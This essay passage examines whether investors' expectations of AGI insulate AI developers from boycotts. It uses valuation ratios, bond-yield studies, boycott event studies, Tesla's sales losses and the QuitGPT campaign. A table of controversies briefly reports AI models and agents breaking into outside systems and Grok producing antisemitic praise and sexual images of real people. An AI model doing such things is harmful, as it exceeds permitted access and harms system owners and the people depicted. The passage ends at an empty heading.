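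OpenAI is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking at least $1.4 trillion. It forecasts revenue of $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026). The valuation is about 36 times its forecast revenue for 2026 (1,250 ÷ 35) and 12 times its forecast for 2027 (1,250 ÷ 105), which assumes that sales triple.

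The gap between 22 and 36 arises partly because Anthropic's ratio uses its latest and largest quarter, while OpenAI's uses the whole of 2026. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. If its fourth quarter only matches its third, it will earn about $50 billion in 2026, which gives a full-year ratio of 30.

The table includes older companies to show what investors have paid for large businesses that had nothing to do with AGI. These companies' ratios are approximate and based on their accounts and share prices at the time.

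| Company | Value | Annual revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, round sought in December 2026 | $1,250 billion | $35 billion (forecast for 2026) | 36 |
| Cisco, at its peak in March 2000 | $550 billion | $19 billion (financial year 2000) | 29 |
| Facebook, at its IPO in May 2012 | $104 billion | $4.2 billion (latest quarter × 4) | 25 |
| Anthropic, at its IPO in November 2026 | $1,500 billion | $68 billion (latest quarter × 4) | 22 |
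| Google, at its IPO in August 2004 | $23 billion | $2.8 billion (latest quarter × 4) | 8 |
| Coca-Cola, at the end of 2024 | $270 billion | $47 billion (2024) | 6 |

A high valuation ratio shows that investors expect growth, which they can do without expecting AGI. AI developers have far higher ratios than Coca-Cola, as the insulation claim would suggest, but Facebook had a higher ratio at its IPO than Anthropic does, and Facebook's investors were paying for advertising on a social network. Cisco, which made internet equipment, lost most of its value within three years because its customers stopped ordering.

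Anthropic's ratio even looks low for its growth. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, while Facebook's was growing less than 50% a year when it went public. Investors who paid 22 times revenue must have expected Anthropic's growth to slow sharply, or thought its business much riskier than Facebook's.

If Anthropic's investors want a return of 8% a year on its $1.5 trillion IPO price, the company must be worth about $2.2 trillion after five years (1.5 × 1.08⁵). If the market then values it at 6 times revenue, like Coca-Cola, it will need sales of roughly $370 billion a year. A 15% return would require about $500 billion. To reach these targets, Anthropic would have to grow by 40% to 50% a year for five years, and faster if it sells many more shares in the meantime. That is very ambitious, but Alphabet, which sells mostly advertising, has already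 passed the lower target, with sales of around $400 billion in 2025.

This calculation does not rule out a bet on AGI, because an investor could reach the same $1.5 trillion by expecting only modest sales from today's kind of product and adding a small chance of an enormous payoff. The prospectus also makes it hard to separate a bet on AGI from a bet on an ordinary business. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. On that plan, even building a business the size of Alphabet depends on winning much of the race against those rivals.

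### Do prices follow revenue?

Changes in a valuation give a better clue to what investors are paying for than its level does. If most of Anthropic's price were a fixed bet on a distant payoff, the price should not move much with quarterly sales. Mowshowitz puts revenue growth in the third quarter at about 45%, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. Subtracting the second and third quarters from the nine-month total leaves about $4.6 billion for the first.

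| Date of valuation | Valuation | Quarterly revenue × 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $18 billion (first quarter) | 21 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $46 billion (second quarter) | 21 |
| November 2026 | $1,500 billion | $68 billion (third quarter) | 22 |

In nine months, the valuation and the revenue both nearly quadrupled, so the ratio between them barely moved. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran had expected something like this. In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026), he recalls arguing that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI using measures such as annualised revenue, based on what others pay for each dollar of sales, rather than value them by forecasting the cash they will produce.

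The steady ratio counts against the simple form of the insulation claim. If investors pay 21 or 22 times revenue whatever the revenue is, a campaign that permanently costs Anthropic a tenth of its sales also costs it a tenth of its value, the same proportion as a consumer brand would lose. Investors react to lost sales whether they care about the sales themselves or treat them as a sign of who is winning the race to AGI.

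But three valuations are a small sample, and better models may have raised both revenue and hopes of AGI. Campaigners could also reduce some developers' revenue more easily than others'. OpenAI claims nearly 100 million paying subscribers, so it is more exposed to a consumer boycott. Anthropic's growth came mainly from business customers, according to Oreskovic, so campaigners who want to reduce its revenue would have to persuade corporate purchasing departments. A company that has built its software around a model will not switch as readily as someone with a monthly subscription.

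Anthropic's share price has moved too much since the IPO for revenue alone to explain. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) reported that by 2 December they had risen 34% in a week, with a month left in the quarter. Newly listed shares often swing like this, but such swings also suggest that much of the price depends on opinions about a distant future.

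Wall Street analysts have mostly treated Anthropic as an ordinary company with unusual prospects. Khan's *Chasing New Frontiers* (2026) assessed its competitive advantages, use of capital and main risks, as an analyst would for any company. Rob Oliver of the investment bank Baird called the shares a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears", according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), but set a target just 13% above the market price. Analysts' targets usually look only a year ahead, so Oliver may expect much larger gains later, but clients who follow such targets will still notice a bad quarter.

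### Looking for AGI in interest rates

Share prices are an awkward test of whether investors expect transformative AI, because nobody knows which companies will profit from it. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates instead, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save at all. Both expectations make lenders scarce and push rates up. In a standard model, the real interest rate is roughly

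r = ρ + γg + m

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal as people get richer, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and m is 0, the rate is 3%. If people expect 10% growth a year, the rate rises to 11%. If they instead expect 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it rises to 8%.

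When the three economists first published the argument in January 2023, the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate under 2%. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, in the next few decades. In the later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they compared countries and found that long-term real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, as the model implies.

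The conclusion is open to two objections. First, investors might expect AGI to make a few people rich and leave most without work. Those who fear losing their income would save more, which lowers interest rates. Second, even an investor who is sure that interest rates are too low may not bet on them rising, because the bet could lose money for years before it paid off.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) measures how US bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made transformative AI seem closer, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, they fell on average, on both government and corporate bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes, whether extinction or extraordinary abundance,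 were less likely.

This does not show that investors had ruled out AGI, because they could only come to think an extreme outcome less likely if they had given it some chance before. Yields also react to surprises, so an impressive model can lower them if investors had expected a better one. The sample is small, and other economic news may have moved bonds in the same weeks.

Both tests predate the models of 2026. Damodaran noted in October that interest rates were rising, as the theory predicts if more people now expect AGI. But inflation, government deficits and heavy borrowing to build data centres would also raise rates, so the rise is not yet much evidence that expectations have changed.

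The insulation claim could be true even if most bond investors don't expect AGI, because only the owners of AI developers need to expect it. While the developers were private, a few optimists could own them. But Anthropic's public shareholders are likely to include some of the pension funds and insurers that hold long-term bonds, and an institution that lends for 30 years at a low real rate is not acting as if AGI were imminent.

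Such an institution may, however, own AI shares as insurance, a possibility that Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, set out in *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025). If AI might destroy the value of people's work and their other investments, they will pay a high price for shares that would do well in that event, even if they think it unlikely. Such shareholders have little reason to sell over a boycott, or even a poor quarter, as long as they think the developer could still win.

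## Share-price studies: what boycotts and protests cost listed companies

The claim that investors' bets on AGI insulate AI developers compares them with listed consumer companies, so it depends just as much on how badly boycotts and protests hurt those companies. If a boycott hardly moves the shares of a brewer or a restaurant chain, a bet on AGI cannot be shielding AI developers from much.

### Separating one event from the rest of the market

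Shares move every day for many reasons. To find out what a boycott cost, researchers use an event study, which estimates how a company's shares would have moved without the event and compares that with what they actually did. The researchers take a period before the boycott, typically about a year, and work out how closely the shares followed the market. The abnormal return on any later day is then

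abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the percentage the shares usually move when the market moves 1%, and α is their usual daily return when the market doesn't move.

Suppose a clothing chain has an α of 0.02% and a β of 1.2. On the day activists announce a boycott, the market rises by 0.5%, so the chain's shares should rise by 0.62% (0.02 + 1.2 × 0.5). They fall by 0.4% instead, which makes the abnormal return −1.02%. The next day the market and the shares both drop by 1%. The shares should have dropped by 1.18%, so the abnormal return is +0.18%, even though shareholders lost money. Adding the two days gives a cumulative abnormal return of −0.84%. If the chain is worth $10 billion, the boycott seems to have cost its shareholders $84 million.

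That figure includes the effect of anything else investors learned about the chain on those two days, so researchers usually drop cases in which the company also reported earnings, changed its chief executive or made other important news. They also have to choose how many days to count. Activists often announce a protest in advance, so a short window can miss investors who sold early, but a long one picks up more unrelated news.

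Event studies require daily share prices, so researchers cannot use them to measure what a scandal cost a private company such as OpenAI, or Anthropic before November 2026.

### The average fall is small

Much of the best evidence comes from the sociologist Brayden King. He and a colleague used the *New York Times* to identify 342 protests against listed American companies between 1962 and 1990 for which usable share prices were available. King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) applied the same method to 133 boycotts reported by five national newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Some boycotts targeted several companies, so the analysis covers 177 cases of a company facing a boycott.

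| Events | Days counted | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| All 342 protests | From 20 days before to 5 days after | −1.03% |
| All 342 protests | The day before and the day itself | −0.27% |
| 274 protests with no other major company news | From 20 days before to 5 days after | −0.40% |
| 274 protests with no other major company news | The day before and the day itself | −0.30% |
| 177 boycott targets | The day of the announcement and the day after | −0.46% |

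The largest figure in the table, a 1.03% fall over 26 days, is the least reliable. It shrinks to 0.40% when companies that made other news are left out, so much of the fall may have been unrelated to the protests. The other estimates all lie between about 0.25% and 0.5%.

For the consumer brand in the valuation model, a fall of 0.46% equals about three weeks of profit. That is a third of what the brand would lose if a boycott cut its cash flow by a tenth for two years. When activists announce a boycott, investors evidently expect it to do less damage than this, or to fail.

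Even these small averages are uncertain, because individual results vary so much. In the boycott study, the standard deviation of the two-day returns was 3.6 percentage points, about eight times the average fall. With 177 cases, the standard error of the average is about 0.27 points (3.6 ÷ √177), so the average fall is only 1.7 times its standard error. The protest results are similarly borderline once companies with other news are left out. Boycotts and protests probably lower share prices, but detecting the effect takes hundreds of cases. An event study of a single boycott against one AI developer could not detect an effect unless it were unusually large.

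In 1991 the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel adopted a policy of not employing gay and lesbian staff. Activists protested at its restaurants and called for a boycott. There was no evidence that sales dropped, yet in a single month the shares did 26% worse than expected. Shareholders later proposed a resolution to make the company change its policy. One extreme month can have other causes, but the case fits the view King gave BYU News in *BYU study stock prices drop when protests make headlines*, that investors' reaction to protests has "more to do with perceptions or information than immediate financial damage".

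If a boycott lowers the typical listed company's share price by about half a percent, an AI developer whose investors ignore boycotts completely is only half a percent better off. Investors' bets on AGI could therefore shield developers and still explain very little about why campaigns against them succeed or fail.

### What makes the fall larger

In the data from 1962 to 1990, shares did about 4 percentage points worse when a protest concerned workers, and about 5.5 points worse when it concerned consumers, than when it concerned other subjects. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they make sense because a company cannot operate without workers and customers. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the *New York Times* went with a further fall of about 0.1 points, so the fall was roughly 2 points larger for a 30-paragraph article than for the typical eight-paragraph one. Neither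 the number of protesters nor combining the protest with a boycott made a clear difference.

On this evidence, a campaign about a chatbot that harms its users should worry investors more than a campaign about human extinction. The nearest historical parallel to AI safety protests is probably the movement against nuclear power, and in that case investors did eventually become alarmed. The Long Island Lighting Company had public support when it planned a nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, protesters shifted the debate from energy supply to safety and emergency planning. Investors lost confidence, costs rose, and the company abandoned the plant. But the protesters could point to a real accident, and the plant needed a licence that officials could refuse.

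For boycotts, the choice of target mattered more than anything the activists did. King estimated that when activists announced a boycott, the share price of a company with ten times as many employees fell about 1.6 percentage points more. Companies with plenty of spare cash lost slightly less. So did companies that ranked well in *Fortune* magazine's list of admired companies, apparently because investors trusted them to cope. The size of the activist group, a public demonstration and a celebrity's support had no measurable effect on the initial fall.

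Boycotts by large organisations got about ten times as much later newspaper coverage as those by informal groups, and celebrity support roughly quadrupled that coverage. Admired companies also attracted more of it, so the reputation that protected them at first left them more exposed if the story continued.

Further coverage seems to have cost companies more than the announcement did, though a popular summary exaggerates the pattern. According to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a targeted company's shares dropped by nearly 1% for each day of national press coverage. The underlying paper does not report a steady daily loss. It estimates that shares rose slightly on a day of new coverage if little had appeared before, and that each earlier article lowered that day's return by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. For the boycotts with the most coverage, that adds up to a fall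 of about 2.8% around a new article. Few boycotts received that much coverage. The average target received 0.6 further articles in the following six months, and none received more than six.

It is also hard to tell whether news coverage makes the shares fall. Journalists may write more about a boycott because the shares are falling, and King found slightly more coverage when shares fell early in a boycott. A boycott that stays in the news may also involve a more serious offence, which would worry investors even if nobody wrote about it.

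Disney's case shows how press coverage of a boycott could hurt a company without hurting its sales. In 1997 the National Hispanic Media Coalition called for a boycott over Disney's poor record of hiring Latino executives. Local politicians supported the boycott, and all five newspapers covered it. Disney's sales stayed strong, but its shares fell 3.48% below their expected level. Disney then promised to promote eight Latinos to top positions, and the coalition ended the boycott.

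Some of these findings suggest that an AI developer's shares could withstand a protest for reasons unrelated to AGI. In the protest data, shares fell less if the company had already been in the news a lot, presumably because investors had little left to learn about it. Google and Microsoft have been in the news for decades and have plenty of cash. If their investors ignore an AI protest, the coverage and cash may explain it just as well as a belief about AGI would. A fair test would compare them with an equally rich and famous consumer company, but none of these studies does that.

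### Falls that reverse, and concessions that cost money

Some older studies found no lasting loss, and a few found no loss at all. In 16 boycotts of listed American companies organised by trade unions, share prices fell at first but recovered almost all of the loss within 15 trading days. King's windows end too early to show a recovery like that. A 1997 study found that the target's value rose on the day of a boycott or boycott threat. In 2012, another study found no significant effect from boycotts organised over the internet. Because individual returns vary so widely, studies with samples this small can easily get different results by chance.

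The campaign against apartheid in South Africa was far bigger than any of these, and it also had little visible effect on share prices. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) studied pressure from legislators and shareholders on companies with South African operations. They found "little discernible effect" on the companies' value, which they attributed to how little business the companies did there. Their event study used ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008).

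A company that earns 1% of its profit in South Africa can lose at most about 1% of its value there, whatever its investors believe. By the same reasoning, a campaign that threatened OpenAI's and Anthropic's right to train large models would put nearly their whole value at risk, because AI is most of what they sell.

Giving in can cost shareholders money too. Meznar, Nigh and Kwok (1994), in *Effect of Announcements of Withdrawal from South Africa on Stockholder Wealth*, found that companies' shares fell significantly when they announced they were leaving South Africa, especially if they left early. By contrast, White and Kare, in *The Impact Of Consumer Boycotts On The Stock Prices Of Target Firms*, found that shares fell when consumer boycotts began and rose when they ended. The difference probably depends on how much the company gives up. A company that ends a boycott by changing an advertisement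 wins back its customers at almost no expense, while one that leaves a country loses its business there. For an AI developer, allowing outside audits alongside its own tests would be closer to the small concession of changing an advertisement. Halting the training of larger models would be closer to leaving a country, and investors who value the developer for its chance of reaching AGI could well punish it for agreeing.

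About a quarter of boycotted companies gave activists what they wanted, according to a Scholars Strategy Network summary of King's work. King (2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy media attention, and that this attention had a larger effect if the company's reputation had already declined. King (2011) tested whether companies conceded because their shares had fallen. A fall in the share price weakly predicted concessions, but the link was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for the number of newspaper articles.

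King concludes that newspaper coverage matters more than the share price. But his estimate of the share price's effect was 0.10 before and after he included coverage, and its margin of error changed only slightly, so managers may have been reacting to both. If managers dislike bad press for its own sake, investors' bets on AGI would not shield a developer from it.

Companies can also respond without conceding. McDonnell and King describe how boycotted companies publicise their good works, which dilutes the criticism without answering it. An AI developer could do the same by announcing a safety grant in the week of a protest.

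All of this evidence predates social media or comes from its early years, and it covers only campaigns that a national newspaper reported. Unreported boycotts probably had even less effect, so the true average may be lower. In 2017 King wondered whether boycotts had become so common that their effect was "becoming diluted". He suggested in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that companies might do better to wait for the news coverage to pass.

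### Lost sales and lost share value

A boycott can reduce a company's sales, which campaigners often cite as proof that it worked, without detectably affecting the share price. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) reports that sales fell by 4.7% after the 1990s campaigns against clothing sweatshops, and that the underwear maker Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras. Fruit of the Loom belonged to Berkshire Hathaway, which was worth more than $100 billion, so no event study could have found the loss in Berkshire's share price. Campaigners who target xAI now face the same problem, because its shareholders also own SpaceX's rockets and satellites.

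Customers' anger also tends to fade. *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour* (Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert, 2026) summarises earlier research on companies whose chief executives took political positions. After the head of a food company praised Donald Trump, the company's sales rose temporarily in Republican counties, and the boycott by Trump's opponents had only a limited effect. Reactions to chief executives who spoke out on gun control were also short-lived.

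Bud Light is the best-known exception. In April 2023 conservatives began to boycott the beer over a promotion with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. Its owner, Anheuser-Busch InBev, reported that American revenue fell by 10.5% in the second quarter and 13.5% in the third. The company's shares lost about a fifth of their value in two months. By the end of the year they had regained most of that, although Bud Light's lost drinkers had not returned. Anheuser-Busch InBev earns most of its revenue outside the United States, and investors seem to have decided that the damage would be limited to one brand in one country.

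The retailer Target lost more share value, but it is less clear how much the boycott contributed. In January 2025 Target ended several diversity programmes, and customers who had supported them organised a boycott. Comparable sales fell by 3.8% in the following quarter, and the company named the reaction to its decision as one of several causes. Its shares dropped by about 30% between the end of January and late May, and had not recovered by the end of the year. But new tariffs were also raising the cost of imported goods, and Target had been struggling before the boycott.

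Both companies lost far more than half a percent, at least for some months. So the rare boycott that changes what people buy can frighten a listed consumer company's investors, even though the average boycott has little effect on them. A good test of the insulation claim would be a company that lost customers on this scale while its investors were betting on a distant technology.

### Tesla: a carmaker priced on future technology

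Tesla comes close. It sells cars to the public, so customers can easily boycott it, but investors value it largely for driverless taxis and humanoid robots that it has barely begun to sell. In late 2025 it was worth about $1.6 trillion, roughly 17 times its annual revenue, while most large carmakers are worth less than one year's revenue.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter in October 2022, spent about $300 million supporting Republican candidates in 2024, and then led the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency. This was unusually bad for Tesla's relationship with its customers, because Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to buy its cars. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025.

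Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, estimated how many American sales Tesla lost because of Musk's politics. They used monthly county registrations of new electric and hybrid cars from March 2020 to April 2025, and each county's votes in the last two presidential elections. If Musk's politics drove buyers away, Tesla's sales should have weakened most in Democratic counties after October 2022.

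They did, but the simplest version of the comparison does not work. It assumes that Tesla's sales were following the same trend in Democratic and Republican counties before Musk bought Twitter, but sales had been growing faster in Democratic counties. Gillingham and colleagues therefore made two other estimates based on different assumptions.

One estimate extends the earlier trend in a straight line. Before October 2022, the gap between a wholly Democratic county and a wholly Republican one grew each month by 0.147 Teslas per 10,000 registered vehicles. Afterwards it shrank by 0.048 a month, a change of 0.195. The number of sales that Tesla lost in a county in a given month is then

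lost sales = 0.195 × months since October 2022 × Democratic share × (vehicles ÷ 10,000)

For a county with 100,000 vehicles where Democrats win 60% of the vote, the formula gives 0.195 × 30 × 0.6 × 10, or about 35 lost Teslas in April 2025, 30 months after the purchase. Adding up every county and month gives 1.02 million cars.

The other estimate compares Tesla's sales with sales of other makers' electric and hybrid cars in the same counties. By this measure, Democratic and Republican counties had followed similar trends, especially in the year before the Twitter purchase. The researchers assumed that every buyer Tesla lost bought one of these other cars, which is close to what the straight-line method implied, and arrived at 1.26 million lost sales. Without Musk's politics, Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more cars in the United States over the period.

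Tesla had other problems that could explain some of the lost sales. CleanTechnica's article *Study Showing Elon Musk Politics Cost Tesla 1 Million Sales Is Wrong* lists an ageing range of cars, growing competition and possibly a shortage of people who wanted a Tesla but didn't yet have one. Despite its headline, the article accepts that the estimate sounds about right. These problems would not distort the estimate if they affected all counties equally, but they may not have. Democratic counties had bought the most Teslas, so they would have run out of new buyers first. Democrats may also have been keener on rivals' new electric cars. Either effect would make the study overstate the damage done by Musk's politics.

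The straight-line estimate is also weak because a popular model's fast early growth rarely continues for another 30 months. Both methods assume that Republicans did not change their buying, but this matters less, because the researchers checked it using survey answers and found that the total would change by no more than 8%. It is safe to conclude that Musk's politics drove away a great many Tesla customers, but the figure of a million is much less certain.

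Evidence from Germany supports the same conclusion and has a cleaner design. In December 2024 Musk endorsed the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). Buggle and colleagues followed Tesla registrations in 400 German districts before and after the endorsement. Until then, registrations had followed parallel trends in districts with strong and weak AfD support. Afterwards, sales in the quarter of districts where the party was strongest rose by about 30% relative to the others. Even in districts that favoured the Greens, Germans who already owned a Tesla did not rush to sell it, which takes more money and effort than not buying one.

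Tesla's sales could have risen in AfD districts relative to other districts and still fallen overall. To estimate the total loss, the researchers compared Tesla with a benchmark built from other electric brands. Tesla sold about 13,000 fewer cars in the first half of 2025 than the benchmark predicted, a shortfall of 63%. Some of the lost buyers probably chose brands in the benchmark, which would exaggerate the gap. If all of them did, the true loss was 6,500 cars, worth at least €241 million. The researchers call this total suggestive, because Tesla's German sales vary widely from quarter to quarter.

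Tesla's shares nearly doubled in the six weeks after the election of November 2024, as investors expected Musk's closeness to President Trump to help the company, for example with rules on driverless cars. The shares then lost more than half their value between mid-December and 8 April 2025. The whole American market fell by about 18% over the same period, largely because of fears about tariffs. Tesla's shares usually move about twice as much as the market, so a rough event study would put the expected fall at 36% and the abnormal fall at about 18 percentage points. Falling sales, anger at Musk and fading hopes of political favours were plausible reasons for the abnormal fall.

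Later in April, Musk told investors that he would soon spend much less time on government work, and the shares rose the next day. This may be a case of reputational pressure working through investors, even at a company whose share price is based on expected future profits. But Musk's government appointment was limited to 130 days a year, so he would have had to cut back anyway.

By December 2025 Tesla's shares had passed their December 2024 record, although the company delivered about 9% fewer cars worldwide in 2025 than in 2024. The valuation model may explain why. At $40,000 a car, 1 to 1.26 million lost sales over two and a half years come to $16 billion to $20 billion a year, or up to a fifth of Tesla's revenue. If investors valued the car business at one year's revenue, which is generous for the industry, it would make up about 6% of Tesla's share price. Permanently losing a fifth of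 that business would cost shareholders little more than 1%.

Tesla's shares might have been even higher without Musk's politics, so their record price does not prove that the lost customers cost investors nothing. No event study can measure damage that builds up over 30 months. Investors were also not betting on AGI as such. Many believe Tesla's plans depend on Musk personally, and they may have tolerated behaviour they would not accept from another chief executive.

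Tesla shows that a stock-market listing is not enough to make a company sensitive to bad press. Shareholders could sell on any trading day, and short sellers could bet against the company. Tesla lost customers on a scale that few boycotts achieve, yet investors paid more for its shares than ever. Their beliefs about what they were buying mattered more than the listing.

AI developers may not have the same protection. Tesla's shares reached a record as its car sales fell, but Anthropic's valuation rose in step with its revenue during 2026, so losing customers would probably hurt Anthropic more. Tesla also had around $40 billion in cash and short-term investments in 2025, and did not need to sell new shares when its share price halved that spring. A developer short of cash might have had to sell shares at the lower price.

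## Case record: what happened to AI developers' funding during scandals

Tesla's shareholders could react to bad press on any trading day, but until 2026, investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could seldom sell their shares. The best measure of their reaction is therefore the price the next buyers agreed to pay. The table lists those prices alongside the main controversies since 2023, with Google's share price for comparison. It includes employees' sales of existing shares because outside investors bought those too.

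| When | Controversy | Next price |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Google: an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contains a factual error | Alphabet's shares fall 7.7% in a day |
| November 2023 | OpenAI: the board fires Altman, who returns within days | February 2024: staff sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion |
| February 2024 | Google: its Gemini model draws historically absurd pictures of people | Alphabet's shares fall 4.4% in a day |
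| May 2024 | OpenAI: safety researchers resign, and contracts that silence former staff come to light | October 2024: round at $157 billion, up from $80 billion |
| July 2025 | xAI: its chatbot Grok praises Hitler | January 2026: round at $230 billion, up from $113 billion |
| August 2025 | OpenAI: parents sue over the suicide of a son who had confided in ChatGPT | October 2025: staff sell shares at $500 billion, up from $300 billion |
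| January 2026 | xAI: Grok makes sexual images of real people | February 2026: SpaceX buys xAI at $250 billion, up from $230 billion |
| February and March 2026 | OpenAI: Pentagon contract and QuitGPT boycott | March 2026: round closes at $852 billion, up from $500 billion |
| February and March 2026 | Anthropic: the Pentagon labels it a supply-chain risk | May 2026: round at $965 billion, up from $380 billion |
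| July to September 2026 | Anthropic: its models break into outside systems | November 2026: IPO at $83 a share, which values the company at more than the $965 billion of May |
| July to October 2026 | OpenAI: its agents break into outside systems | IPO put off; private round still unfilled in December |

Until the autumn of 2026, new buyers of a private developer's shares always paid more than the previous buyers had, whatever had been in the news. The insulation claim predicts this, but it would also happen if scandals cost developers money and the AI boom brought in more. Some individual cases are more informative because we know when investors committed their money, what they told the company, and who else was pressuring it.

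### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT, an online campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT, took off in early February 2026. Its organisers objected that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a political group that supports President Trump, and that the immigration agency ICE used an OpenAI model to screen job applications. Later that month the organisers claimed 700,000 supporters.

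The campaign grew sharply after 27 February, when talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down. Anthropic had wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. A week later the organisers' count had passed 2.5 million, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). The count included people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app, or only shared news of the boycott on social media.

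Nobody outside the campaign has verified its count of 2.5 million supporters, but the count gives a rough upper limit on OpenAI's lost revenue. If every supporter had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $50 million a month, or 2.5% of the $2 billion in monthly revenue it reported. The actual loss must have been far lower, since many supporters used the free version or only shared a post.

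Independent data confirm that users were angry that weekend. On Saturday 28 February, US removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, to about four times as many, according to estimates by the app analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). The article compares this with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent". That cannot be right, because an app that lost 9% of its users every day would lose half of them in about a week. The 9% is more likely the usual day-to-day change in removals.

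A fourfold rise in deletions is hard to interpret without knowing how many people delete the app on an ordinary day. If one user in 2,000 normally deletes it, then one in 500 did that Saturday. Subscribers who delete the app also keep paying until they cancel.

The download figures were probably worse news for investors, because they showed people choosing a rival. ChatGPT's American downloads fell by 13% that Saturday, after rising by 14% the day before. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, and overtook ChatGPT's for the first time, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose by 775%.

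None of this caused a visible collapse in OpenAI's user or subscriber numbers. At the end of March, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers. News reports had already cited 900 million at the height of the boycott, so growth may have slowed, but the number is too rounded to tell. OpenAI has since claimed nearly twice as many subscribers.

The $122 billion funding round that closed on 31 March is weaker evidence of investor indifference than it appears, because investors had committed most of the money by late February. OpenAI announced $110 billion of it on 27 February, according to investingLive (2026), and Bloomberg reported that most of the financing had been in the works for months. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, which supplied that $110 billion, had seen only the campaign's early weeks when they committed, before the Pentagon deal set off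 the largest wave of cancellations.

The remaining $12 billion or so is a better test. It came from a broader group of investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026). The February investors had valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their money went in. The final valuation, minus the $122 billion raised, is also $730 billion, so the investors who joined during the boycott paid the same price as those who had committed before it. This is real evidence of insulation, though weaker than the headline figure suggests, because a company can hardly change its price halfway through a round, and anyone who thought the boycott justified a lower price would have stayed out.

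### What OpenAI changed, and for whom

OpenAI did make some concessions. Its original contract let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Critics pointed out that the government can legally buy location records and browsing histories from data brokers, and might not count these as private. On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI published an extra clause. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including surveillance that uses purchased data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.

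Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported that Altman had asked the Pentagon for the changes and that the two sides had not yet formally signed them. The effect of the changes is disputed. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled messages that week only raised more questions about what it would do for the government. The Pentagon kept its right to all lawful uses, and the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials could describe as accidental.

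Pressure from investors probably doesn't explain the concession. OpenAI had just secured $110 billion, and it rewrote the contract over a single weekend, long before a loss of subscribers could have shown up in its accounts. Pressure from staff is a more likely explanation. Dozens of OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use. In a post to employees that he later shared publicly, Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI also had reason to fear losing staff, since Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal that week.

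Customers were leaving that same weekend, and Altman was trying to answer thousands of questions on X, so it is impossible to say how much each group contributed. Conceding was also easier because OpenAI had little to lose. A Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance, and OpenAI kept the contract. The new clause didn't address QuitGPT's original complaints, which were Brockman's donation and the work for ICE.

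### Grok and xAI's investors

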